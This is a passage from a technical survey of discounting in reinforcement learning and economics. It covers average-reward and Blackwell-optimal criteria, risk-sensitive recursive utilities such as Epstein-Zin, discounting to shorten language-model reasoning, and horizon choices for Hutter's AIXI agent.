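where (0, σ) is σ delayed by one period with a 0 in the gap. By translation, u is at least as good as v exactly when σ is at least as good as (0, σ). By compensation, σ is as good as itself delayed with its average in the gap. By improvement, that is at least as good as (0, σ) exactly when the average lead is zero or more. This is average overtaking. If the averages of u and v differ, a separate argument shows that the higher one wins.

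The compensation principle is close to the conclusion, so a sceptic learns more from the longer list of axioms. Translation is also a strong assumption, because it excludes an agent that values an even income. Adding the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, … turns 2, 0, 2, 0, … into a constant 2 but makes other streams more uneven, which can change how that agent ranks them. The axioms therefore still assume that rewards add up over time. They avoid the conflict between equal treatment and complete rankings because they don't require the agent to rank every conceivable stream.

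### Why γ drops out of a continuing task

A continuing task has no natural end and no return to a fixed starting point. Suppose an agent follows one policy for so long that the share of time it spends in each state settles down, and that these shares don't depend on where it started. If we pick its current state at random according to those shares, its state at every later step has the same distribution, so its expected reward at every later step is the gain g. The average discounted value is then

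g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by this average gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whatever γ is.

This seems to contradict the fact that Sam's best policy depends on γ. The values at γ = 0.9 show why it doesn't:

| | Party when healthy, relax when sick | Always relax |
|---|---|---|
| Value when healthy | 67.1 | 64.7 |
| Value when sick | 54.9 | 52.9 |
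| Share of weekends healthy | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| Average value | 62.5 | 63.6 |

Partying when healthy has the higher discounted value in both states, so it is the optimal discounted policy. But it makes Sam sick more often, and being sick has the lower value, so the average value over the weekends he lives through is lower. A discounting agent chooses what is best from its current state and gives little weight to how that choice affects the states it will be in much later. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) warns that maximising discounted value is a different goal from maximising average reward.

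### Naik and colleagues' case against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, used this equality to argue that discounting is the wrong objective for large continuing tasks. An optimal discounted policy has the highest value of any policy in every state. A finite MDP always has such a policy if the agent can choose its action separately for each state. Real problems have too many states for that, so programs use function approximation, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters determines the action in every state. The formula usually cannot represent the optimal policy, so the agent needs the best policy that the formula can represent.

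There may be no best policy among those. Suppose γ is 0.6 and Sam must do the same thing every weekend. "Always party" is worth 19.4 when he is healthy and 6.9 when he is sick, while "always relax" is worth 16.8 and 7.2. Each policy is better in one state, so neither is optimal under the usual definition.

Comparing policies requires deciding how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the starting states because an agent that runs forever may never see them again. Weighting states by how often each policy visits them in the long run ranks the policies by average reward, whatever the value of γ. They conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly.

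Naik and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but their title is too strong. Weighting by the starting states gives every policy a single number, which makes the optimisation problem well defined. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the discounted objective this way. In the example, Sam should always party if the chance that he starts out healthy is above about 11 per cent, and should otherwise always relax. Naik and colleagues' objection to this weighting is a judgement about what the designer of an endless task should want.

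Whether that judgement is right depends on what γ means. If γ reflects a chance of stopping, the task isn't endless, and the early states matter because the agent may never reach the later ones. If γ reflects real impatience, switching to average reward changes the agent's goal. The argument is strongest in the common case where the designer cares about long-run performance and introduced γ only for convenience. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting a "crutch" in such cases, since researchers train programs on the discounted sum and then usually judge them by total or average reward.

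Average reward doesn't always produce a single ranking either. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms, can never leave it, and must choose the same action in both. If "left" earns a reward of 1 per step only in the first room and "right" does so only in the second, which policy has the higher average reward depends on where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on the starting state.

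*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the argument as a reason to avoid discounting in continuing tasks, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses average reward for simulated price-setting programs because of it.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Naik and colleagues gave two reasons not to seek good long-run performance by discounting with a γ near 1. Most learning algorithms become less stable as γ rises, and the γ required depends on details of the environment that the designer doesn't know.

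Grand-Clément and Petrik defined the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number such that, for every larger γ, every optimal discounted policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This number can be higher than the γ from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses between three short streams: 1 now; 0, then 6, then −8; or 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Taking 1 now is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. At γ = 3/4, however, the last stream is also worth 1, so a program that solves the problem with that γ may return it, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor in this example is therefore 3/4.

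The middle stream in this example is worth more than a reward of 1 now when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and less when γ is below or above that range. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A designer who tries several values of γ and always gets the same policy therefore can't be sure that γ is high enough.

They also derived a safe value for any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. The γ at which two policies change places is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is a root of the same polynomial. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together. For n states, this gives

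1 − γ_bw > 1 / (2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N), with N = 2n−1 and L = 2n · R · m^(2n) · 4ⁿ,

where γ_bw is the Blackwell discount factor, m is a common denominator of all the rewards and probabilities, and R is the largest numerator of any reward.

For Sam, n = 2, m = 20 and R = 200, so the formula guarantees the right policy if γ is within about 10⁻³⁰ of 1. The true threshold is 0.968. A γ of 1 − 10⁻³⁰ would put half the discount weight more than 10²⁹ weekends away. Methods that need about 1/(1−γ) rounds can't use the bound, but a program that knows the whole MDP can, because the running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits in γ, and that number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

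Later work narrowed the gap. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduced the number of digits needed by a factor proportional to n, the number of states. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues improved the bounds again in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026), for a class of two-player games that includes MDPs. Better proofs cannot eliminate the problem, because some cases require γ to be very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with random transitions in which 1/(1−γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million at 60 states.

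The requirement is much milder if transitions are certain and the designer needs only the highest gain. A result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson (1996) implies that 1/(1−γ) then only has to exceed 8Wn³, where n is the number of states and the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size. Steady and Invest together need 12 states, with W = 2, so a γ above 0.99996 is safe, which is still far above 0.933.

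Near-ties are one reason the threshold can be so high. In the choice between Direct and Detour with c = 1.001, a discounter takes the better option, Detour, only if γ exceeds 0.998. Extreme near-ties may be rare in practice. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) add a small random amount to every reward in a two-player game without chance moves. They prove that the best long-run strategies can then be found in polynomial time on average by a method that keeps raising γ towards 1.

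### Learning the best policy from data

When c is exactly 1, Direct is better for every γ below 1, so the Blackwell discount factor falls from almost 1 to 0. An agent that has to estimate rewards from noisy observations can't tell 1 from 1.001 with certainty, so it can't work out the threshold with certainty.

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, asked what such an agent can learn. They assumed that it can get from any state to any other, so that no early mistake traps it. In their example, one policy has a gain of 2 and also collects an immediate reward of 3 from one of the states. The other has a gain of 2 + θ and no extra reward, and the agent doesn't know θ. If θ is 0, the extra reward makes the first policy better. But even then, the agent's estimate of θ will be slightly above 0 about half the time, however much data it has, and an agent that acts on its estimate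 will choose the wrong policy.

Their algorithm treats policies as tied if their estimated gains differ by less than a tolerance, then compares the tied policies' biases, and so on through Veinott's series. The tolerance shrinks as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of observations. Estimation errors typically shrink faster, as t^(−1/2), so the algorithm can eventually distinguish true ties from real differences. Its probability of recommending a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal goes to zero.

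The agent may never know that it has succeeded, though, because if θ is 0, no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive θ. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after finite time with a guaranteed level of confidence if and only if just one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both gain and bias. To their surprise, the condition is the same whether the agent wants a Blackwell-optimal policy or only one with the highest gain. Accepting a nearly optimal policy may avoid the difficulty.

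### Discounting to shorten reasoning

A Blackwell-optimal agent's slight impatience can be useful. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used it to train language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. Long reasoning takes time and computing power, but the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning.

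Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average number of steps to a correct one. For γ close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

As γ approaches 1, the ranking of policies depends first on accuracy, p, and length, L, only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy the model can achieve and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful reasoning. Because the task has a limited number of steps, the total reward is finite even without discounting, so γ is used only to favor shorter reasoning.

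If γ is too low, discounting favours short answers over accurate ones. Suppose a model can be right 91 per cent of the time with 218 tokens or 90 per cent of the time with 170. The more accurate option has the higher discounted value only if γ⁴⁸ exceeds 90/91, which requires γ to be above about 0.9998.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting. These are some of the results, with accuracy as the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt:

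| Model and test | Accuracy without / with discounting | Average tokens without / with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.06 / 91.07 | 218 / 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 / 81.07 | 125 / 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 / 64.55 | 491 / 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 / 61.00 | 1,134 / 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91 / 35.67 | 1,060 / 708 |

The theorem doesn't predict the ten-point gain on AMC 2023, since discounting should at best preserve accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues averaged that result over only five evaluation runs, and they do not determine whether shorter reasoning helps models generalise.

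They also chose γ by trial, reporting the setting that gave the shortest answers among those with training accuracy at least as high as without discounting. So a suitable γ existed for these models, but a designer with a new model would have to search again. When they lowered γ further for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, its answers kept getting shorter and its accuracy could fall. Discounting every token, including those of the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers.

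## 1972 to 2026: separating patience from attitude to risk

Average-reward and Blackwell-optimal agents don't use a fixed discount factor, but they still rank gambles by their mean. An agent that discounts can rank gambles by something other than the mean, but it then has trouble keeping to its plans.

### Two coins

Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles. In the first, a single coin toss before the first step fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 for every step, forever. In the second, it tosses a new coin at each step and gets 1 or 0 for that step alone. The expected reward at each step is 0.5 either way, so both gambles have an expected discounted return of 0.5/(1−γ), and an agent that maximises expected discounted reward must be indifferent between them. At γ = 0.9, both are worth 5, but the first gives a return of either 0 or 10, while the return from the second has a standard deviation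 of only about 1.15.

In *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, Van den Heuvel (2008) considers this indifference a strong assumption, because a consumer may well dislike lasting shocks more than temporary ones.

Replacing each reward r with a utility u(r) doesn't help, because both gambles are then worth (u(0) + u(1))/(2(1−γ)). The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so their values depend only on the odds at each step, not on whether good luck at one step goes with good luck at the next.

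A curved u makes the agent cautious about gambles within a step and also changes how it spreads consumption over time. Suppose u is the square root of consumption. An even chance of 16 or 4 has an expected utility of 3, the same as a sure 9, so the agent would give up a tenth of its average consumption to avoid the risk. If γ is close to 1, the agent is also almost indifferent between consuming 16 today and 4 tomorrow and consuming 9 on both days. It would therefore give up about as much average consumption to avoid a fluctuation it knows is coming as to avoid a gamble. *Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model* objects that traditional preferences do not separate these two attitudes. For example, someone with a seasonal job may not mind an uneven income but still hate to gamble.

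### An exponential utility for the total

Of the increasing functions of the return that the expected utility axioms allow, Ronald Howard and James Matheson (1972) chose an exponential one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the discounted form:

J = −(1/θ) ln E[ e^(−θG) ],

where G is the return and θ, a positive number, measures risk aversion. J is the sure return that the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. For small θ, it is approximately the mean of G minus θ/2 times its variance. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the single coin is worth 0.69 and the fresh coins 4.36.

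With an exponential utility, past rewards don't affect later choices, because they multiply the expected utility of every option by the same factor. With a square-root utility, high early rewards would make the agent more willing to take risks. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz handle such utilities by adding the return so far and the current discount weight to the state.

Discounting still makes the best policy depend on the time step. Viewed from step 0, a gamble t steps away is scaled down by a factor of γᵗ, so the agent's risk aversion toward it is only θγᵗ. Researchers later proved that, in general, no Markov reward expresses a goal of this kind.

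Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example by Jaquette (1976). With γ = 1/2, an agent chooses between two options at every second step. The risky option gives nothing now and then 0 or 8 with equal probability one step later. The safe option gives 1 now and has a 0.1 probability of giving 8 one step later. Discounted to the time of the choice, the risky option is worth 0 or 4, with a mean of 2, and the safe option is worth 1 or 5, with a mean of 1.4. At θ = 1, J is 0.68 for the risky option and 1.10 for the safe one, so the safe option is better at the first choice. By the second choice, the agent's effective risk aversion has fallen to 1/4, and J is 1.52 for the risky option and 1.26 for the safe one, so the risky option is better then and at every later choice.

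This agent satisfies all four expected utility axioms but violates stationarity, because it prefers the safe option when the choice is immediate and the risky one when the same two steps come before both. It therefore can't be both consistent and invariant. If it applies θ = 1 afresh at each choice, it will always choose the safe option, even when it had planned to take the risk. If it ties its risk aversion to the date, it keeps to its plan, but its risk aversion falls over time, halving every 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, its risk aversion would stay at θ and the conflict would disappear.

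Jaquette also stated that in a finite MDP the best plan eventually follows one stationary policy forever. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) identifies a false inequality in his proof and gives a new proof. The difference in value between two stationary policies is a smooth enough function of risk aversion that it can't change sign infinitely often near zero. One policy is therefore best for every risk aversion in some interval starting at zero, and the agent's risk aversion at time t, θγᵗ, eventually falls into that interval and stays there. The result can fail with infinitely many states.

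### Caring when the news arrives

Porteus (1975) removed the dependence on the date by using the same θ at every step, as *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (γ/θ) ln E[ e^(−θV(s′)) ] }.

At each step the agent replaces the uncertain value of the next state with a certain value it considers equally good, then discounts that value. A stationary policy is now optimal. In Jaquette's example, that policy is to play safe every time. The agent is also time-consistent, because it plans with the same values it will later use to choose.

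Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted this approach for these reasons. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study how much data an agent needs to learn such a policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops learning algorithms for Porteus's formulation and warns that applying the exponential directly to the discounted return can make behaviour time-inconsistent.

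The drawback is that the agent cares when it learns the outcome of a gamble, even if it can't use the information. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent gets 10 or 0 in ten steps, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 1. If the toss happens now, the agent faces a discounted 3.49 or 0, which is as good to it as a sure 0.66. If the toss happens just before payment, the agent first replaces the 10 or 0 with a sure 0.69, then discounts that to 0.24. The odds and the payment date are the same, but the early toss is worth almost three times as much.

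David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) built a general theory of such preferences for a finite horizon. The expected utility theorem assumes that two gambles are identical if they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Kreps and Porteus dropped this assumption for gambles that resolve at different dates. They kept the expected utility axioms for gambles that resolve at the same date, and they kept time consistency.

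### Separate parameters for risk and time

Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, extended this approach to an infinite horizon and separated the attitude to risk from the willingness to shift consumption over time. With c for current consumption and V′ for the value from the next step on, their best-known recursion is

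V = [ (1−γ)c^(1−ρ) + γM^(1−ρ) ]^(1/(1−ρ)), where M = ( E[ V′^(1−α) ] )^(1/(1−α)).

M is the sure future value that the agent considers as good as the uncertain one, and α is the agent's aversion to risk. The number 1/ρ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the agent moves consumption between dates. In this formula, α and ρ are positive and neither equals 1. If α and ρ are equal, the agent ranks futures by expected discounted utility.

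Suppose the two coins give consumption of 1 or 4 per step instead of 0 or 1, with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/2. Constant consumption of c has value c, so V′ is 1 or 4 for the single coin.

| | Single coin | Fresh coins |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| α = 2 | 1.60 | 2.17 |

At α = 1/2, which equals ρ, the agent is indifferent between the single coin and fresh coins, as the standard formula requires. At α = 2, the single coin is worth 1/(1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1.6, and the agent prefers fresh coins. It still ranks all certain futures as before, because α affects only gambles.

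Like Kreps and Porteus, Epstein and Zin keep time consistency but drop the assumption that the agent is indifferent to when uncertainty resolves. Their general theory also covers agents that violate the independence axiom for gambles within a single date.

An observer may not be able to measure patience and attitude to risk separately, even in a model that gives each its own parameter. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a model of household saving by Luo and Young (2010) in which an observer can't tell risk aversion from a different discount factor using data on consumption and savings. A household may save because it is patient or because it fears a bad year. Whether greater risk aversion increases saving also depends on the model. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) proved that more risk-averse agents save more under Porteus's kind of recursion, but this isn't always true under Epstein and Zin's.

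### Paying for useless news

An agent with α greater than ρ prefers to learn outcomes early. With α = 2 and ρ = 1/2, it would give up about 1.6 per cent of its consumption at every step to see the results of all the fresh coins in advance. It would give up more to learn early about a lasting risk. Suppose it consumes 2.25 for ten steps and then a single coin toss fixes its consumption at 1 or 4 for ever. It would give up about 7 per cent of its consumption to have the coin tossed immediately, even though it couldn't act on the result.

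Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, objected that economists had used recursive utility to explain asset prices without checking how much their parameters implied an agent would pay to resolve risk early. They argued that this check should be part of choosing the parameters. With the parameters that Bansal and colleagues used in 2012, the agent would give up 85 per cent of its wealth to learn all its future consumption shocks early. That is hard to reconcile with the many investors who seldom check how much they own. People do value early news because it helps them plan, but that benefit can't explain the 85 per cent, because the agent in the calculation cannot act on what it learns.

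An agent whose discount factor depends on its reward can also prefer fresh coins without giving up reward for useless news. Suppose again that each coin gives a reward of 0 or 1, and let the factor be 0.9 after a reward of 0 and 0.8 after a reward of 1. The single coin gives a value of 0 or 1/(1−0.8) = 5, with a mean of 2.5. The value U of fresh coins satisfies U = 0.5 + 0.85U, so U ≈ 3.33. This agent maximises expected utility, so it doesn't care when uncertainty resolves, and it is time-consistent. But it has no single γ, and the same varying factor determines both its patience and its caution.

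### Risk-sensitive learning with any discount function

Moghimi and colleagues wanted learning programs to combine risk aversion with any discount function that never rises. They go back to applying a utility function to the total return, so the agent's state must include the date and the return so far. When the last step is known, the program works backward from it and computes the whole distribution of returns, not only the mean. It evaluates every later choice using the agent's preferences at step 0. This ties the discount weights to dates, which makes the agent time-consistent.

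In a small example, an agent must commit to one of six payoffs at different delays. Where two amounts appear, they are equally likely. Each combination of risk aversion and discounting leads to a different choice:

| Risk aversion | Geometric, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 or 0 at step 3 | 40 or 0 at step 1 |
| θ = 0.5 | 40 or 10 at step 5 | 70 or 20 at step 9 |
| θ = 1.5 | 20 for sure at step 7 | 40 or 30 at step 11 |

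Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier payoff and the risk-averse agents later ones. Under these weights, each further step of delay reduces a payoff's value by more than 20 per cent before step 3 and by less than 20 per cent after it, so the risk-neutral agent takes the nearest gamble. The risk-averse agents avoid the early gambles anyway, and they lose little by waiting longer for something better. An observer who ignored risk aversion would mistake some of this waiting for patience.

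For larger problems, Moghimi and colleagues approximate the discount function by a mixture of geometric ones. The program learns the returns for each γ separately and combines them using weights. At each step, it multiplies each γ's weight by that γ, then rescales all the weights. An agent facing an unknown hazard updates its beliefs in the same way as it survives. An earlier method by William Fedus and colleagues (2019) kept the original weights throughout, so its agent in effect restarted its hyperbolic discounting at every step.

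Moghimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The time-consistent version did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent. Both versions used hyperbolic discounting, so the result supports consistency but isn't evidence on whether hyperbolic discounting is better than geometric. They trained for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so the gap could be different after full training.

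They also prove that an agent with exponential utility loses little by eventually switching to a risk-neutral policy with a constant γ. The loss is at most θR²D²/8, where R is the range of one-step rewards and D is the total discount weight after the switch. With θ = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9 throughout, the bound is about 0.18 for a switch after 20 steps and 0.0003 after 50, compared with returns of up to 10. A designer can therefore limit the computationally demanding risk-sensitive calculation to the early steps.

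### Blackwell optimality for risk-averse agents

Blackwell's theorem relies on having only finitely many stationary policies to compare. But an agent that applies an exponential utility to its discounted return may have no optimal stationary policy, so the comparison must also include date-dependent plans, and there are infinitely many of them.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* presents a weaker result that does hold, which Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner first proved in 2024. The agent's best plan gives a rule for each date. For any fixed date n, if γ is close enough to 1, an agent that uses the rule for date n at every date gets the best possible long-run average, adjusted for risk at the original θ. How close γ must be depends on n. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that every action in every state has some chance of leading to every state.

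The rule for a fixed date can differ from the policy the agent finally settles on. As γ approaches 1, the agent's risk aversion at any fixed date n approaches θ. But for any fixed γ below 1, its risk aversion falls towards zero as time passes. In Jaquette's example with θ = 1, the agent chooses the safe option for about 55 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 550 at γ = 0.999, then the risky one forever. Without discounting, the safe option is always better at θ = 1. A designer who uses a discounted problem to find a cautious long-run policy should therefore use the rule from the start of the plan rather than the one the agent settles on.

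## 2000 to 2026: how far ahead to look in an unknown world

An agent that doesn't know how its world works has to spend time finding out, and its discount function affects how much. Marcus Hutter's universal agent AIXI is the extreme case. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) assumes only that some computable probability distribution governs the agent's world. AIXI considers every such world and gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so simple worlds count for more. It updates these weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over all the worlds that remain. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it as a theoretical standard. Hutter saw only one significant arbitrary choice in the definition, which was how far ahead to count rewards.

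### Lifetimes, windows and γ

If the agent will run for exactly m steps, it can add up the rewards until step m. But a designer seldom knows m, because how long people run a system depends on how well it works. The sum also treats early and late rewards alike, so an agent may put off all its rewards until near the end, which gives people little reason to keep it running. If the agent instead always looks the same number of steps ahead, as many chess programs do, it changes its plans, like the agent that postponed for ever.

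Geometric discounting avoids both problems, but it fixes the agent's horizon at about 1/(1−γ) steps, however old the agent gets. Hutter pointed out in 2006 that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task. This matters more for AIXI than for Sam, because AIXI is supposed to do well in every computable world.

### Immortal agents are lazy

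A designer could try to avoid choosing a lifetime by letting it grow without limit. Hutter gave a version that always produces an answer when there are finitely many actions. At least one of them is the best next action for arbitrarily long lifetimes, and the agent takes such an action.

Hutter then showed how badly this can fail. Suppose an agent that works s days in a row earns s² days of holiday. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and each working day gives 0. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off, and with 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 and take 10,000 off. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday starts, so an agent with an endless lifetime works every day and never gets any reward. Hutter summarized this as "immortal agents are lazy". His 2006 paper makes the same point with the single reward that grows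 the longer the agent waits. An agent with no last step never collects it.

Good endless plans exist in the holiday example, so the fault lies in copying the first moves of ever longer finite plans. The agent could work 1 day and take 1 off, work 2 and take 4 off, work 3 and take 9 off, and so on. After 100 rounds it would have worked 5,050 days and had 338,350 days off, and its long-run average reward would approach 1, the highest possible. A geometric discounter also takes holidays, but shorter ones. Among plans that repeat a single cycle, an agent with γ = 0.99 does best with 11 days of work and 121 off, for a long-run average of 0.92. Longer cycles would raise the average, but they delay the first holiday too much for this agent.

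In 2003, Hutter was not sure how much the choice of horizon mattered. He thought any sufficiently large and simple lifetime might do, and suggested 2^(2^16) steps, but also thought the horizon might turn out to be a central problem for planning in general.

### Horizons that grow with age

Another solution is to attach the weights to fixed dates. Suppose the weight on step k is 1/(k(k+1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). The weights from step k onwards then sum to 1/k, because all the other terms cancel. The weights from step 2k onwards sum to half as much, so the effective horizon at age k is k steps. The agent looks 10 steps ahead at age 10 and 1,000 steps ahead at age 1,000. It still keeps to its plans, because the relative weights of any two dates never change. Hutter found the idea appealing partly because people of age k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

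When this agent chooses between Steady and Invest at age k, Invest is worth 2k/(k+10) times as much to it as Steady. So it chooses Steady before age 10 and Invest afterwards.

Hutter compared several sets of weights. The quasi-horizon in the last column is the total weight left divided by the weight on the current step:

| Weight on step k | Weight left at step k | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon |
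|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime: 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | m − k + 1 |
| Geometric: γᵏ | γᵏ/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 1/(1−γ) |
| Quadratic: 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 |
| Power: k^(−1−ε) | about k^(−ε)/ε | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about k/ε |
| Near-harmonic: 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about k ln k |

At age 100, the effective horizon is 13.5 steps for γ = 0.95, 100 for the quadratic weights and about 10,000 for the near-harmonic ones. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a case between geometric and quadratic. With weights of e^(−√k)/√k, the effective horizon grows roughly as 1.4 times the square root of the agent's age, to about 139 steps at age 10,000. (The formula in the thesis gives about half of this, because it omits a factor of 2.)

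In 2003, Hutter had preferred a weight of 2^(−K(k)) on step k, where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. This makes the agent even more far-sighted, with a horizon that grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a less patient agent can shrink the rewards over time instead of changing the weights. Hutter thought that power weights might meet every practical need, but as a theorist he was uncomfortable with limiting the horizon from the start. By 2006 he was recommending weights of 1/k².

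These weights need no preset time scale, but someone has to choose when to start counting the agent's age. Two agents with the same beliefs in the same situation can make different choices because one is older, and restarting the count makes an agent short-sighted again.

### When the average and the discounted value agree

Hutter also proved a link between discounting and averaging that holds far beyond finite MDPs. It applies to any stream of rewards between 0 and 1 and any discount weights that never rise and have a finite total. Let Vₖ be the discounted value of the stream from step k onwards, divided by the total weight of those steps so that a constant reward of r has value r. If the average reward over the first n steps converges to U as n grows, and Vₖ also converges as k grows, then Vₖ converges to U.

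One limit can exist without the other. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a long-run average of 1/2. With geometric weights, the value just before a 1 is

(1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 1/(1+γ),

and just before a 0 it is γ times that. At γ = 0.9, Vₖ alternates for ever between 0.526 and 0.474. A value of γ closer to 1 narrows the gap but never closes it. With quadratic weights, Vₖ starts at 0.69, 0.39, 0.58 and 0.44, and is within 0.003 of 1/2 by step 100.

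Hutter's conditions for one limit to imply the other depend on how fast the quasi-horizon grows. Runs of good or bad luck must become short compared with the agent's age for the average to settle, and short compared with the horizon for the discounted value to settle. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a stream whose average settles also has a discounted value that settles. If it grows at most in proportion to age, a stream whose discounted value settles also has an average that settles. Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions, so for them each limit exists whenever the other does.

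Longer runs of 1s and 0s separate the cases more clearly:

| Rewards | Average | Geometric value | Quadratic value | Near-harmonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates around 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

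The theorem holds only if the weights never increase. For example, if every odd step has a weight of 0, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every odd step and 0 at every even step has a discounted value of 0 but an average reward of 1/2.

The theorem compares two measures of the same reward stream, so it doesn't imply that a discounting agent maximises its average reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses Steady, where both limits are 1, over Invest, where both are 2.

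### What impatience costs a learner

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A is known to give 0.6. Lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks the chance that it gives 1 is one in ten. A single pull of B would settle the question. With γ = 0.9, pulling A for ever is worth 6. Pulling B once and then staying with the better lever is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.86,

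so the agent pulls A. Pulling A teaches it nothing about B, so it faces the same choice at the next step and makes it the same way for ever. If B is in fact the good lever, the agent gets 0.6 per step for the rest of time when it could have had 1.

The agent is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward given its beliefs. It would try B if it were more patient, with γ above 25/27, or about 0.926. But if it thought the chance was one in a hundred, γ would have to exceed 0.993. For any γ below 1, there is some lever that is worth trying in the long run but that the agent won't try. Hutter cites work on such problems from the 1980s, by Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt and by P. R. Kumar and Pravin Varaiya, which shows that a Bayes-optimal agent with any γ below 1 can get stuck with the worse option.

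With quadratic weights, the agent also begins with A, but it tries B at about its 25th step. At step k, the next step counts k/(k+2) times as much as the current one, and this ratio reaches 25/27 at k = 25. Because the ratio keeps rising towards 1, the agent will eventually try B for any chance above zero. Hutter reports that agents with such weights eventually do as well as if they had known the environment from the start, both in lever problems like this one and in MDPs where every state remains reachable.

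A long horizon isn't enough for optimal behaviour in every environment. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, cites a 2010 result by Laurent Orseau that AIXI explores too little to reach optimal behaviour, even eventually. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a stronger 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter. When values are scaled between 0 and 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, is guaranteed to end up within 1/4 of the best achievable value in general environments.

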